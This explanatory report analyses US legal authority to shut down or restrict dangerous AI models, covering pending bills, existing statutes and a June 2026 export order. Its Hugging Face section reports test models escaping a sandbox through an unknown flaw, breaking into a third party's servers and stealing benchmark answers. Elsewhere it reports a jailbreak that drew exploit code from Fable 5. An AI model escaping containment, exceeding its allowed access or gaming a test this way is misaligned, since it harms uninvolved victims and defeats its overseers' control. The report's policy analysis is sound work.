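# Federal power to stop or restrict dangerous AI systems in the United States: legal design and precedents

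## What the power is and why Congress is debating it

An intervention order is a government order to stop, restrict or change how a technology operates because of a danger. Federal agencies in the United States issue such orders against aircraft, medicines, pipelines and banks. Congress has never passed a statute that expressly lets an official issue one against an AI system, but since July 2026 members of both parties have introduced bills that would create that power.

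The bills matter because a federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Even if an official is right that an AI model is about to cause a disaster, they can order its developer to switch it off only if a statute allows that order, against that kind of company, on those facts. Otherwise, the company can ask a court to set the order aside.

Most regulatory statutes work slowly. Congress sets a duty, an agency fills in the details by rule, and a company that breaks the rule gets notice and a hearing before it is penalized, sometimes years after the violation. An emergency order takes effect immediately, before any full hearing. It is usually based on a danger, so a company can receive one without having broken any rule. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains both kinds of power. The Department of Homeland Security could fine a company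 up to $2 million a day for failing to keep a working off switch, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. It could also order a shutdown and consider the company's objections afterwards. Lawyers use the word "trigger" for the facts that must exist, or that an official must find to exist, before the government may use such a power. The "finding" is the official's written conclusion, with reasons, that those facts exist.

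### How a company switches a model off

Each AI model at issue is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which the developer sets during training. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep the weights of their best models on servers they own or rent, and sell access. A customer sends a request through a website or a programming interface, and the servers compute an answer (a step called "inference") and send it back.

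A model hosted this way is fairly easy to stop. The company can block one account, cut off a class of users, disable a single ability, slow the servers' output or halt inference altogether. The AI Kill Switch Act lists most of these measures. None of them deletes the weights, so the company can start the model again.

None of this works on an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, argues that a switch-off power applies fully only to hosted models with closed weights, and that the useful time to intervene with open models is before their weights are published. She adds that restricting a hosted American model gains nothing if users can get the same capability from an open or foreign one. That is a sound reason to check what alternatives users have before issuing an order,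 but a weaker argument against having the power, since the most capable current models, known as frontier models, mostly run on their developers' own servers.

Much of the debate concerns critical infrastructure, which federal law defines as systems and assets so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Power, water, pipelines, finance and communications all qualify. An AI system can endanger these services by attacking them, or by failing when their operators depend on it. If operators depend on a system, an order to shut it down could cause the same harm as a failure. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Department of Homeland Security to consider that risk when it writes its rules.

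### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that the company had found an intruder in part of its production systems earlier that week. A malicious dataset had exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The intruder then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. After analysing a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous AI agent had run the whole campaign, though it did not know which model was behind it. The company's own monitoring had detected the intrusion. Its staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

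Five days later OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. It had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability (OpenAI 2026). For the test it had relaxed the models' usual refusals and blocked internet access, except through an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the benchmark, broke in, and took test solutions from its production database. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish.

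The agents did some damage, but it was limited. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing on Hugging Face's machines. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's August account, reports that the agents were executing commands there on 11 July. OpenAI received its first alert and began stopping the test runs on 19 July, then connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. Its first statement credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Reuters report, based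 on people familiar with the investigation, that the company noticed only after the FBI had been notified. Both accounts can be true, and neither shows that OpenAI noticed promptly. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the company on 31 July to ask for a briefing, objecting that it had seemingly failed to detect and disrupt the activity in real time. By then OpenAI had deactivated the research model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access.

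Private companies took every step that ended the incident, and no federal official had a clear power to order any of those steps. Covino and colleagues point out that federal law requires no reports on internal models or on incidents involving them, and that the state laws in California, Illinois and New York probably set their thresholds too high to cover this incident. The closest thing to a federal power to shut down a model was export-control law, which the Commerce Department had used in June against two Anthropic models. According to Lawfare, its editor Alan Rozenshtein has described those controls as a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes from the June episode that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting access to a privately developed model.

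A shutdown power would probably not have ended the July attack sooner, because nobody knew which company to send the order to until 20 July, and by then OpenAI was already stopping the runs. The incident supports the narrower argument that the federal government would have had no evident way to overrule OpenAI if the company had disputed the danger or preferred to finish its tests.

A bipartisan Senate letter of 3 August, quoted in the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, cited the breach as proof that the federal government "cannot be passive". Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models, too, had hacked real systems during testing. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed a slower pace of development. WLRN's *With doomsday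 AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush legislation.

### The bills and where they stand

Two House bills would give a federal official emergency power over AI systems. Their sponsors introduced both on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

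The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The bill covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices, the company offers it to third parties, and the company and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and other non-commercial uses are exempt.

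The condition about third parties fits poorly with the event that drew attention to the bill, because OpenAI never offered anyone the research model that did most of the damage. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would reach such a case, since the bill also excludes incidents that occur within structured testing. The timing explains the poor fit, as the text on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face said anything in public. The revenue test also has a gap. If "such technology" means the particular system, the developer of a model launched this spring would escape the bill until January, because the model earned nothing last year. Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

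The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce as part of a much larger scheme of published safety plans, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later substantial modifications. The heavier duties fall on "large" developers, which have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, and "very large" ones, for which the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The emergency power applies to any developer that has trained or started training a frontier model, whatever its revenue or spending, and it covers development and internal use as well as release. A research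 model like OpenAI's would be covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

Cheaper computing will also affect the two thresholds in opposite ways. The $100 million in the Lieu and Moran test will buy more computing, so the test will exempt larger and larger systems unless Homeland Security adjusts it. A fixed count of operations will cover more developers each year, so the FRONTIER Act lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds.

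Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a milder bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Anews reported that Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for drug prescriptions. The Senate did not vote on the bill's merits.

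One further proposal is broader than these and another is narrower. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493), which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September, would itself impose a pause on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, without requiring an official to find any of them dangerous. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both versions went to committee. Anthropic has circulated a private draft under which only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

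No bill that would create a federal stop order had become law by early December 2026. In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills not enacted by then lapse and must be reintroduced. The FRONTIER Act is pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Trahan is rewriting it. Under her revised summary of 19 November, state laws stricter than the federal one would stand, whereas the original bill would have barred new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A week later, she had not released the revised bill text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without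 Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. The changes reported so far do not affect the emergency power.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They can pass a bill in the House, but they are four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest as an opening for legislation but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. To become law before 2029, a bill therefore needs Republican votes and, in all likelihood, the president's signature.

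### The White House Accord

For now the federal government relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company must monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking into systems. An internal team then tests whether those controls work, an outside auditor tests them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the accord leaves open whether the measures will later become law.

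Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty and gives no official the power to stop an AI system. An auditor who found a dangerous model would report to the company's board, which would decide what to do.

### What a drafter has to decide

Drafters of a stronger power should begin with what existing law allows, because a new statute that carelessly overlaps old ones gives officials two ways to issue the same order and companies grounds to sue over which one applies. The June order is the only recent attempt to restrict frontier models under existing law. Regulators of other hazards have tried most of the designs now proposed, and their record is the best evidence of how each one works under pressure.

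The drafter must then define the trigger for an order and choose who decides whether the facts satisfy it. Under the pending proposals, that could be the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Commerce, a federal judge or the company itself. The drafter must also settle what an order can require, from suspending one account to halting a training run, whether the company gets a hearing before the order takes effect or only afterward, and how soon the order lapses. Rules for court review must address whether a judge may suspend the order while the case is pending, and what would stop an official from using it against a company the administration dislikes. Finally, the drafter must consider how the agency learns of a danger, whether it employs people able to judge the evidence, and what it can do to a company that refuses to comply.

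## Checking what existing law already allows

The leading case on whether an emergency lets the president act without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were hours from a national strike when President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that without steel the troops would run short of weapons. The companies challenged the order that night, and in June the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that Truman lacked the authority to seize the mills.

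Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that Truman's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that it came from neither. Two statutes let the government take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. Its lawyers had called one statute's procedure, in the Defense Production Act of 1950, too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. Anyone drafting an AI power should expect officials in a hurry to go around a procedure that takes weeks.

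Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion provides the usual framework for analyzing disputes over presidential power. A President is strongest when Congress has authorized the act, weakest when he acts against Congress's will, and on uncertain ground when Congress has been silent. Truman was in the weakest position when he seized the steel mills, because Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power for labor disputes in 1947. Congress has not yet voted on the merits of a power to shut down AI systems. If it rejected one, government lawyers would find it harder to argue that an older statute already granted it.

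### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act gives the federal government more power over the ordinary business of American companies than any other law now in force. Under Title I, the President can make a company fill government orders before all others and accept contracts it does not want. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he deems necessary for the national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls the power to put government orders first well established, and the powers to compel contracts and allocate resources largely untested. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

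According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), the Pentagon threatened in February to use the Act to obtain Anthropic's models on terms the company had refused, rather than to shut them down. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat within days and turned to a supply-chain designation instead.

A government lawyer arguing that the President could use the Defense Production Act to stop a model would start from the word "allocate". The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so stopping a model that was attacking power stations or hospitals would fall within its general purpose. Read alone, the Commerce Department's regulations also come close to allowing a shutdown, because they describe a kind of allocation order, the directive, that can require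 a company to stop producing something or prohibit the use of particular services.

The rest of the Defense Production Act's allocation scheme weighs against using it to stop a dangerous AI model. The same regulations confine allocation to cases where supply falls short of national defense needs, or where government orders would badly disrupt the civilian economy. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the President must also find a material scarce, critical and essential to national defense before controlling its distribution in the civilian market. A dangerous model is not in short supply, and switching it off would not relieve a shortage. The government might have a stronger case for claiming the model's servers for defense work, since computing capacity is scarce, but a court would probably recognize that as a pretext if the purpose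 was to stop the model.

A company that disobeyed would risk criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects a company facing such an order to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges sometimes grant within days. He also cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observed that the mere availability of a power can be enough leverage to get a result. Officials can use the Act this way, but a bluff works only while the company's lawyers are unsure whether the Act allows the order.

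The Defense Production Act's best-established use for AI is gathering information. The Biden administration used Title VII of the Act to make developers report on training runs and safety tests, under an executive order that has since been rescinded. An official could use the same authority to find out what a model is doing, but not to stop the model.

The Defense Production Act's priority and allocation powers may soon lapse, though a few of its other provisions never expire. Congress extended the Act from 30 January to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026), and then to 11 December in the stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). On 3 December, the law firm Akin reported in *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) that the White House budget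 office wanted another stopgap lasting until 31 March, which could extend the Act again.

Congress may also narrow the Act when it renews it. H.R. 7688, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would extend the Act to 2031 but allow Title I orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. An official who wanted to stretch the allocation power to cover an AI model would then need one of those declarations.

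### Emergency powers over foreign threats

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, trace it to the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Congress expanded that older law in the 1930s so that a President could declare an emergency in peacetime and control domestic as well as international transactions. Congress cut the power back after committees found that the country had been in a continuous state of emergency for more than 40 years. If Congress had not done so, a President today might have a plausible claim to stop an American company's model by proclamation.

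Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the President must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. He may then block, regulate or prohibit transactions, but only those involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. If an American company's model becomes dangerous while running on American servers, the source of the threat is domestic. The government might be able to meet the property requirement by pointing to foreign customers or investors, but the source of the threat would still be domestic.

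If a foreign group is directing the model, however, the Treasury could use IEEPA to freeze the group's assets and forbid the developer to serve it. Presidents have already used IEEPA against people who carry out malicious cyber activity. The order would bind the American company, but it would only cut off that customer and leave the model running for everyone else.

The main recent authority on the Act's reach is the Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (20 February 2026). President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country, relying on the Act's power to "regulate" importation. The Court held, six to three, that the Act does not authorize tariffs. None of the nine verbs that grant the President's powers under the Act refers to taxing, and Congress has always named duties expressly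 when it let a President impose them.

The tariff ruling matters less for AI than the size of the case suggests. The Court contrasted tariffs with what the nine verbs plainly cover, such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions, and a shutdown order looks much more like a prohibition than a tax. The government would lose an AI case under IEEPA on the statute's foreign limits, which the tariff case did not test, rather than because it had chosen the wrong verb.

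Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which applies more widely than the holding. Under that doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they read a vague statute as granting a power of vast economic or political importance. He rejected any exception for emergency statutes, quoting Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result by reading the text in the ordinary way. In dissent, Justice Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs.

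*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a student note in the Harvard Law Review, describes how administrations have responded to this split by presenting domestic economic measures as national security policy, because judges defer more readily to that. A government defending an AI shutdown would do the same, and its opponents would reply that an order against a US company serving US customers is domestic regulation, where a secure majority of justices supports the major questions doctrine. I expect the size of the order to matter too. A permanent licensing system for AI built on an old emergency statute would be a question of vast importance, but stopping one model for a week is not obviously one.

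IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", so a President cannot use it to regulate the import or export of publications, films, artworks and similar items in any format. In September 2020 a federal judge in Washington blocked the Commerce Department's order to remove TikTok from American app stores, hours before it was due to take effect. The judge held that the order probably exceeded IEEPA because the app carries information and personal communications across borders. Text that a chatbot sends to a user abroad looks similar, but whether model weights count as informational materials is unsettled. Congress later passed a statute aimed at TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

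### Powers over networks and foreign suppliers

Section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606) is the source of the old claim that the President has an internet kill switch. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania calls it little used and largely forgotten. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes it as a sweeping power that the President can use in wartime or a national emergency, which is correct for radio. The Justice Department (1941) advised a few months before Pearl Harbor that the President could close any radio station after proclaiming a national emergency.

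The rule for wire communication, which Congress added in January 1942, is stricter. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the President must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". He may then close any facility for wire communication, or have the government take it over, until no later than six months after the war or threat ends. The Act defines wire communication broadly enough to include services that receive and deliver messages, so a data center answering requests over the internet arguably qualifies. Closing it would be a crude measure because it would also cut off the data center's other customers. Senator Rand Paul, who blocked the Kennedy kill switch bill this September, introduced legislation in 2020 to restrict section 706 because he feared this kind of misuse.

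A newer set of rules, based on Executive Order 13873, covers technology from hostile countries. President Trump signed the order in May 2019, relying on IEEPA. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit or set conditions on deals in communications technology and services. The supplier must be owned, controlled or directed by a "foreign adversary", a list that includes China and Russia, and the deal must pose an undue risk to security or critical infrastructure. The Department first used this power to impose an outright ban in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, after an investigation and a chance for the company to respond. It gave Kaspersky until late September to stop sending updates to existing customers.

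These rules suit a Chinese chatbot but not an American developer's own model, because no foreign adversary supplies it. The procedure would also be slow for an emergency. Since the order rests on IEEPA, a company could invoke the exemption for informational materials here too.

### Emergency directives from the cybersecurity agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would receive the new power under the AI Kill Switch Act, already issues emergency orders about software. Under 44 U.S.C. 3553(h), when a known or reasonably suspected threat endangers a federal agency's information security, the Secretary of Homeland Security can direct the head of that agency to take any lawful action on its systems. On 13 December 2020, hours after learning that Russian hackers had corrupted the SolarWinds network software, CISA told civilian agencies to disconnect or power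 down the product immediately and report by noon the next day.

These directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, including systems that contractors run on their behalf. They don't cover military or intelligence systems, or the rest of the private sector. CISA could therefore make every civilian department stop using a dangerous model and block its traffic by the end of the day, but the developer could continue serving everyone else. CISA could only advise private hospitals and utilities.

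### Asking a judge instead

Under all of the powers above, an official issues the order. The government can instead sue the company and ask a judge for the order, which is the most serious alternative to giving an agency new power. A lawsuit requires no new staff of regulators, an independent judge decides before the order binds, and the company gets a hearing within weeks. A company that defies the order is in contempt of court, which judges can punish with escalating daily fines or jail.

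The government can also get a court order quickly. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the company if sworn facts clearly show that irreparable harm will occur before the company can respond, and the government's lawyer explains why notice should not be required. An order issued without notice lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the company's consent. The company can ask the court to dissolve it on two days' notice. To keep the restrictions in place longer, the government must win a preliminary injunction by showing that it will probably succeed in the case, that irreparable harm is likely without the injunction, and that fairness and the public interest favor it.

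Federal courts are always open for such requests, including nights and weekends. A judge can rule within hours if the papers are ready, so most of the delay comes from gathering evidence strong enough to support a sworn statement. Courts have granted such requests against dangerous software before. In April 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut allowed the government to take over the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and send the malicious program a command to stop running.

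The harder problem is finding a law the company has broken, because a judge cannot stop a model merely for being dangerous. The Federal Trade Commission can sue when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking, or is about to break, a law it enforces. One such law prohibits unfair practices, defined as those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that their benefits do not outweigh. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed, in a case against the Wyndham hotel group, that the Commission can apply this standard to poor cybersecurity. A case against a company that knowingly runs a model that injures the public seems at least as strong.

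The Justice Department's powers have more gaps. It can seek injunctions against continuing fraud and illegal wiretapping, which is how it justified the Coreflood order, but the fraud injunction statute does not cover the general crime of damaging computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, partly fills this gap. Anyone who suffers damage from a violation can sue for an injunction, and the Act counts government bodies as persons, so a federal agency could sue if a model damaged its computers. Proving intent would be difficult. A developer will say that it never meant its model to break into anything, and courts have not settled when an AI agent's intrusion counts as its developer's. The developer's defense weakens once victims have told it what is happening and it has decided to continue.

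Without a statute, the government's legal position is weak. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against railroad strikers based on the government's general authority to protect interstate commerce and the mail, but later courts have been reluctant to extend that reasoning. Judges have also resisted using their own procedural powers to fill gaps in the law. Rozenshtein recalls that in 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, relying on a statute that lets courts issue orders in aid of their jurisdiction. A magistrate judge in New York refused to issue such an order because Congress had chosen not to authorize it.

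Congress could solve this by letting the government sue over the danger itself. It did so in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which Truman declined to use in 1952. Under the act, the President can appoint a board of inquiry when a strike or lockout threatens national health or safety. After the board reports, he can direct the Attorney General to seek an injunction lasting up to 80 days, even if nobody has broken the law. The Supreme Court upheld such an injunction against a steel strike in 1959. In 2002, after a lockout closed the West Coast ports, President George W. Bush appointed a board on October 7 and had a restraining order the next day. Anthropic's draft bill follows the same basic approach.

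### The powers side by side

| Power | Trigger | Whom it binds | What the government can obtain | Does it reach a US company's hosted model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | President deems it necessary for national defense; further findings to control civilian supply | Companies in the United States | Priority for its orders, forced contracts, allocation of goods and services | Doubtful; lapses 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it |
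| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a threat substantially from abroad | People and property under US jurisdiction, where a foreign interest exists | A freeze or ban on transactions | Only the foreign side of the business; information is exempt |
| Communications Act, section 706(d) | Proclaimed state or threat of war | Wire communication facilities | Closure or government control | Arguably, but only with a threat of war |
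| Executive Order 13873 rules | Supplier tied to a foreign adversary, plus undue risk | Parties to the deal | A ban or conditions | No |
| CISA emergency directive | Substantial threat to an agency's information security | Federal civilian agencies | Disconnection and other steps on agency systems | No; it ends federal use only |
| Federal Trade Commission suit | Reason to believe a violation is happening or about to happen | The company | A court order | Yes, if the conduct is unfair or deceptive |
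| Justice Department or victim's suit | Fraud, wiretapping or damage to the plaintiff's computers | The company | A court order | Yes, if the conduct fits the statute |

### A hospital case

Suppose a US company hosts a model that customers use as an autonomous agent, and the agent keeps breaking into hospital networks. Appointment systems fail and some hospitals turn ambulances away. The company accepts that its model is responsible but refuses to shut it down, saying this would hurt thousands of innocent customers.

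CISA can act the same day. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs one of the country's largest hospital systems and is a civilian agency, so a directive could make it block the model's traffic and isolate the affected machines. The directive wouldn't bind private hospitals, so they would have to protect themselves.

The Justice Department should be in court by the next day, with the veterans' hospitals as victims. Private hospitals can file their own suits, because the hacking law expressly lists impaired medical care among the harms that allow a civil claim. Hospital engineers would give sworn statements about the logs, and doctors would do the same about the danger to patients. The company's refusal would be the best evidence of intent, and the harm to patients is plainly irreparable. A judge could order the company to block the agent's access to hospital networks, and to halt the model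 altogether if that failed. Prosecutors could also seek a warrant to seize the servers as instruments of a crime, but a hosted model usually runs on many machines, some shared with other customers, in several places.

Most of the presidential powers don't apply to these facts. Section 706 is unavailable because nobody has proclaimed a threat of war, the foreign-technology rules because the supplier is American, and IEEPA because the danger comes from inside the country. The President could sign a Defense Production Act directive within hours, at least until 11 December, and the company might obey it for fear of prosecution. If the company sued, the government would have to explain why switching off a model counts as allocating it. Export controls would also work quickly, but formally they would restrict foreign access to the model, and the hospitals are in the United States.

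Small changes to the facts weaken the government's position. If no hospital has yet been harmed, and the evidence is a laboratory test showing that the model could cause harm, the government cannot use the hacking law, and the Federal Trade Commission would have to persuade a judge that injury was likely. If the model is unreleased and the company uses it only internally, even the Commission's claim is harder to make, because there are no customers. If nobody knows whose model it is, as at first in the Hugging Face intrusion, the government has no one to sue.

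### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of relying on existing law can point to June, when Commerce took two of Anthropic's models offline within hours without any new statute. Some agencies also interpret older laws broadly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, for instance, maintain that the Defense Production Act lets the government force a company to supply products it does not normally make. Rozenshtein thought the Act's broad allocation language arguably favored the government in the February dispute over contract terms, but that an order to retrain a model would be much harder to defend.

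On shutdowns, however, Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Congress would have to supply real standards and a defined process if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off. He found the legal basis for the June order plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Only days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a government power to block dangerous deployments, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

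The hospital case suggests that both positions are partly right. Once a hosted model is visibly hurting people, a court can probably stop it within a day or two, and an agency order would be faster by hours at most. Existing law is weakest before any harm occurs, when officials have good evidence of a danger but the company has broken no rule. Sponsors of a new power should be able to explain why an official rather than a judge needs to make the decision at that point.

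## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours the company switched both off for every customer worldwide. No earlier federal order had taken a widely used AI model out of service. Officials were worried about what hackers might do with the models in the future, so they would have had little evidence to show a judge. Commerce instead used export-control law, which let it act within about a day.

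### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and was available only to a small group of vetted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with automated filters that block requests resembling hacking. Anthropic had said at launch that probably no company could rule out jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into doing something its safeguards should block.

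Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies its computing, soon found a jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon told senior officials about it on Thursday evening, according to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, from the newsletter keepingpacenews. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) relays press reports that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter himself. It adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told Anthropic's Dario Amodei by phone that the National Security Agency had verified the jailbreak.

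Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account of the text. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a license before it exported either model to any country or gave it to any "foreign person", which in the export rules broadly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered users in Beijing, a foreign student in Ohio, and some of Anthropic's engineers. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

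Anthropic cut off Americans, which Lutnick had not ordered, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A billing address shows roughly where customers live but not their nationality, and many requests do not come from a person logging in. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build models into internal tools and autonomous agents, so those companies would also have to know the nationality of every employee and contractor whose work passed through the model.

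Anthropic had strong reasons not to ignore the order. Under the U.S. Code (2019), a person who willfully breaks an export order faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines for each violation can reach the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. For a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, even one more day of normal service could have produced a huge number of violations.

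### The dispute over the danger

Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had shown officials the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and Anthropic had refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and said the administration issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort.

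Anthropic responded on the evening of the shutdown with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that such a finding should not be enough to recall a commercial model, and that the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. Neither that statement nor Anthropic's 30 June post mentions a request to fix or withdraw the model before the letter came, though if Sacks is right, the company had a chance to avoid the order.

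Anthropic later tested Amazon's examples on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has a stake in the results, but anyone with access to the models and Amazon's report could check them. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* describes an open letter in which more than 100 security experts supported the company's view. They argued that models of this class are not uniquely good at finding vulnerabilities and that the controls had taken the best tools away from defenders.

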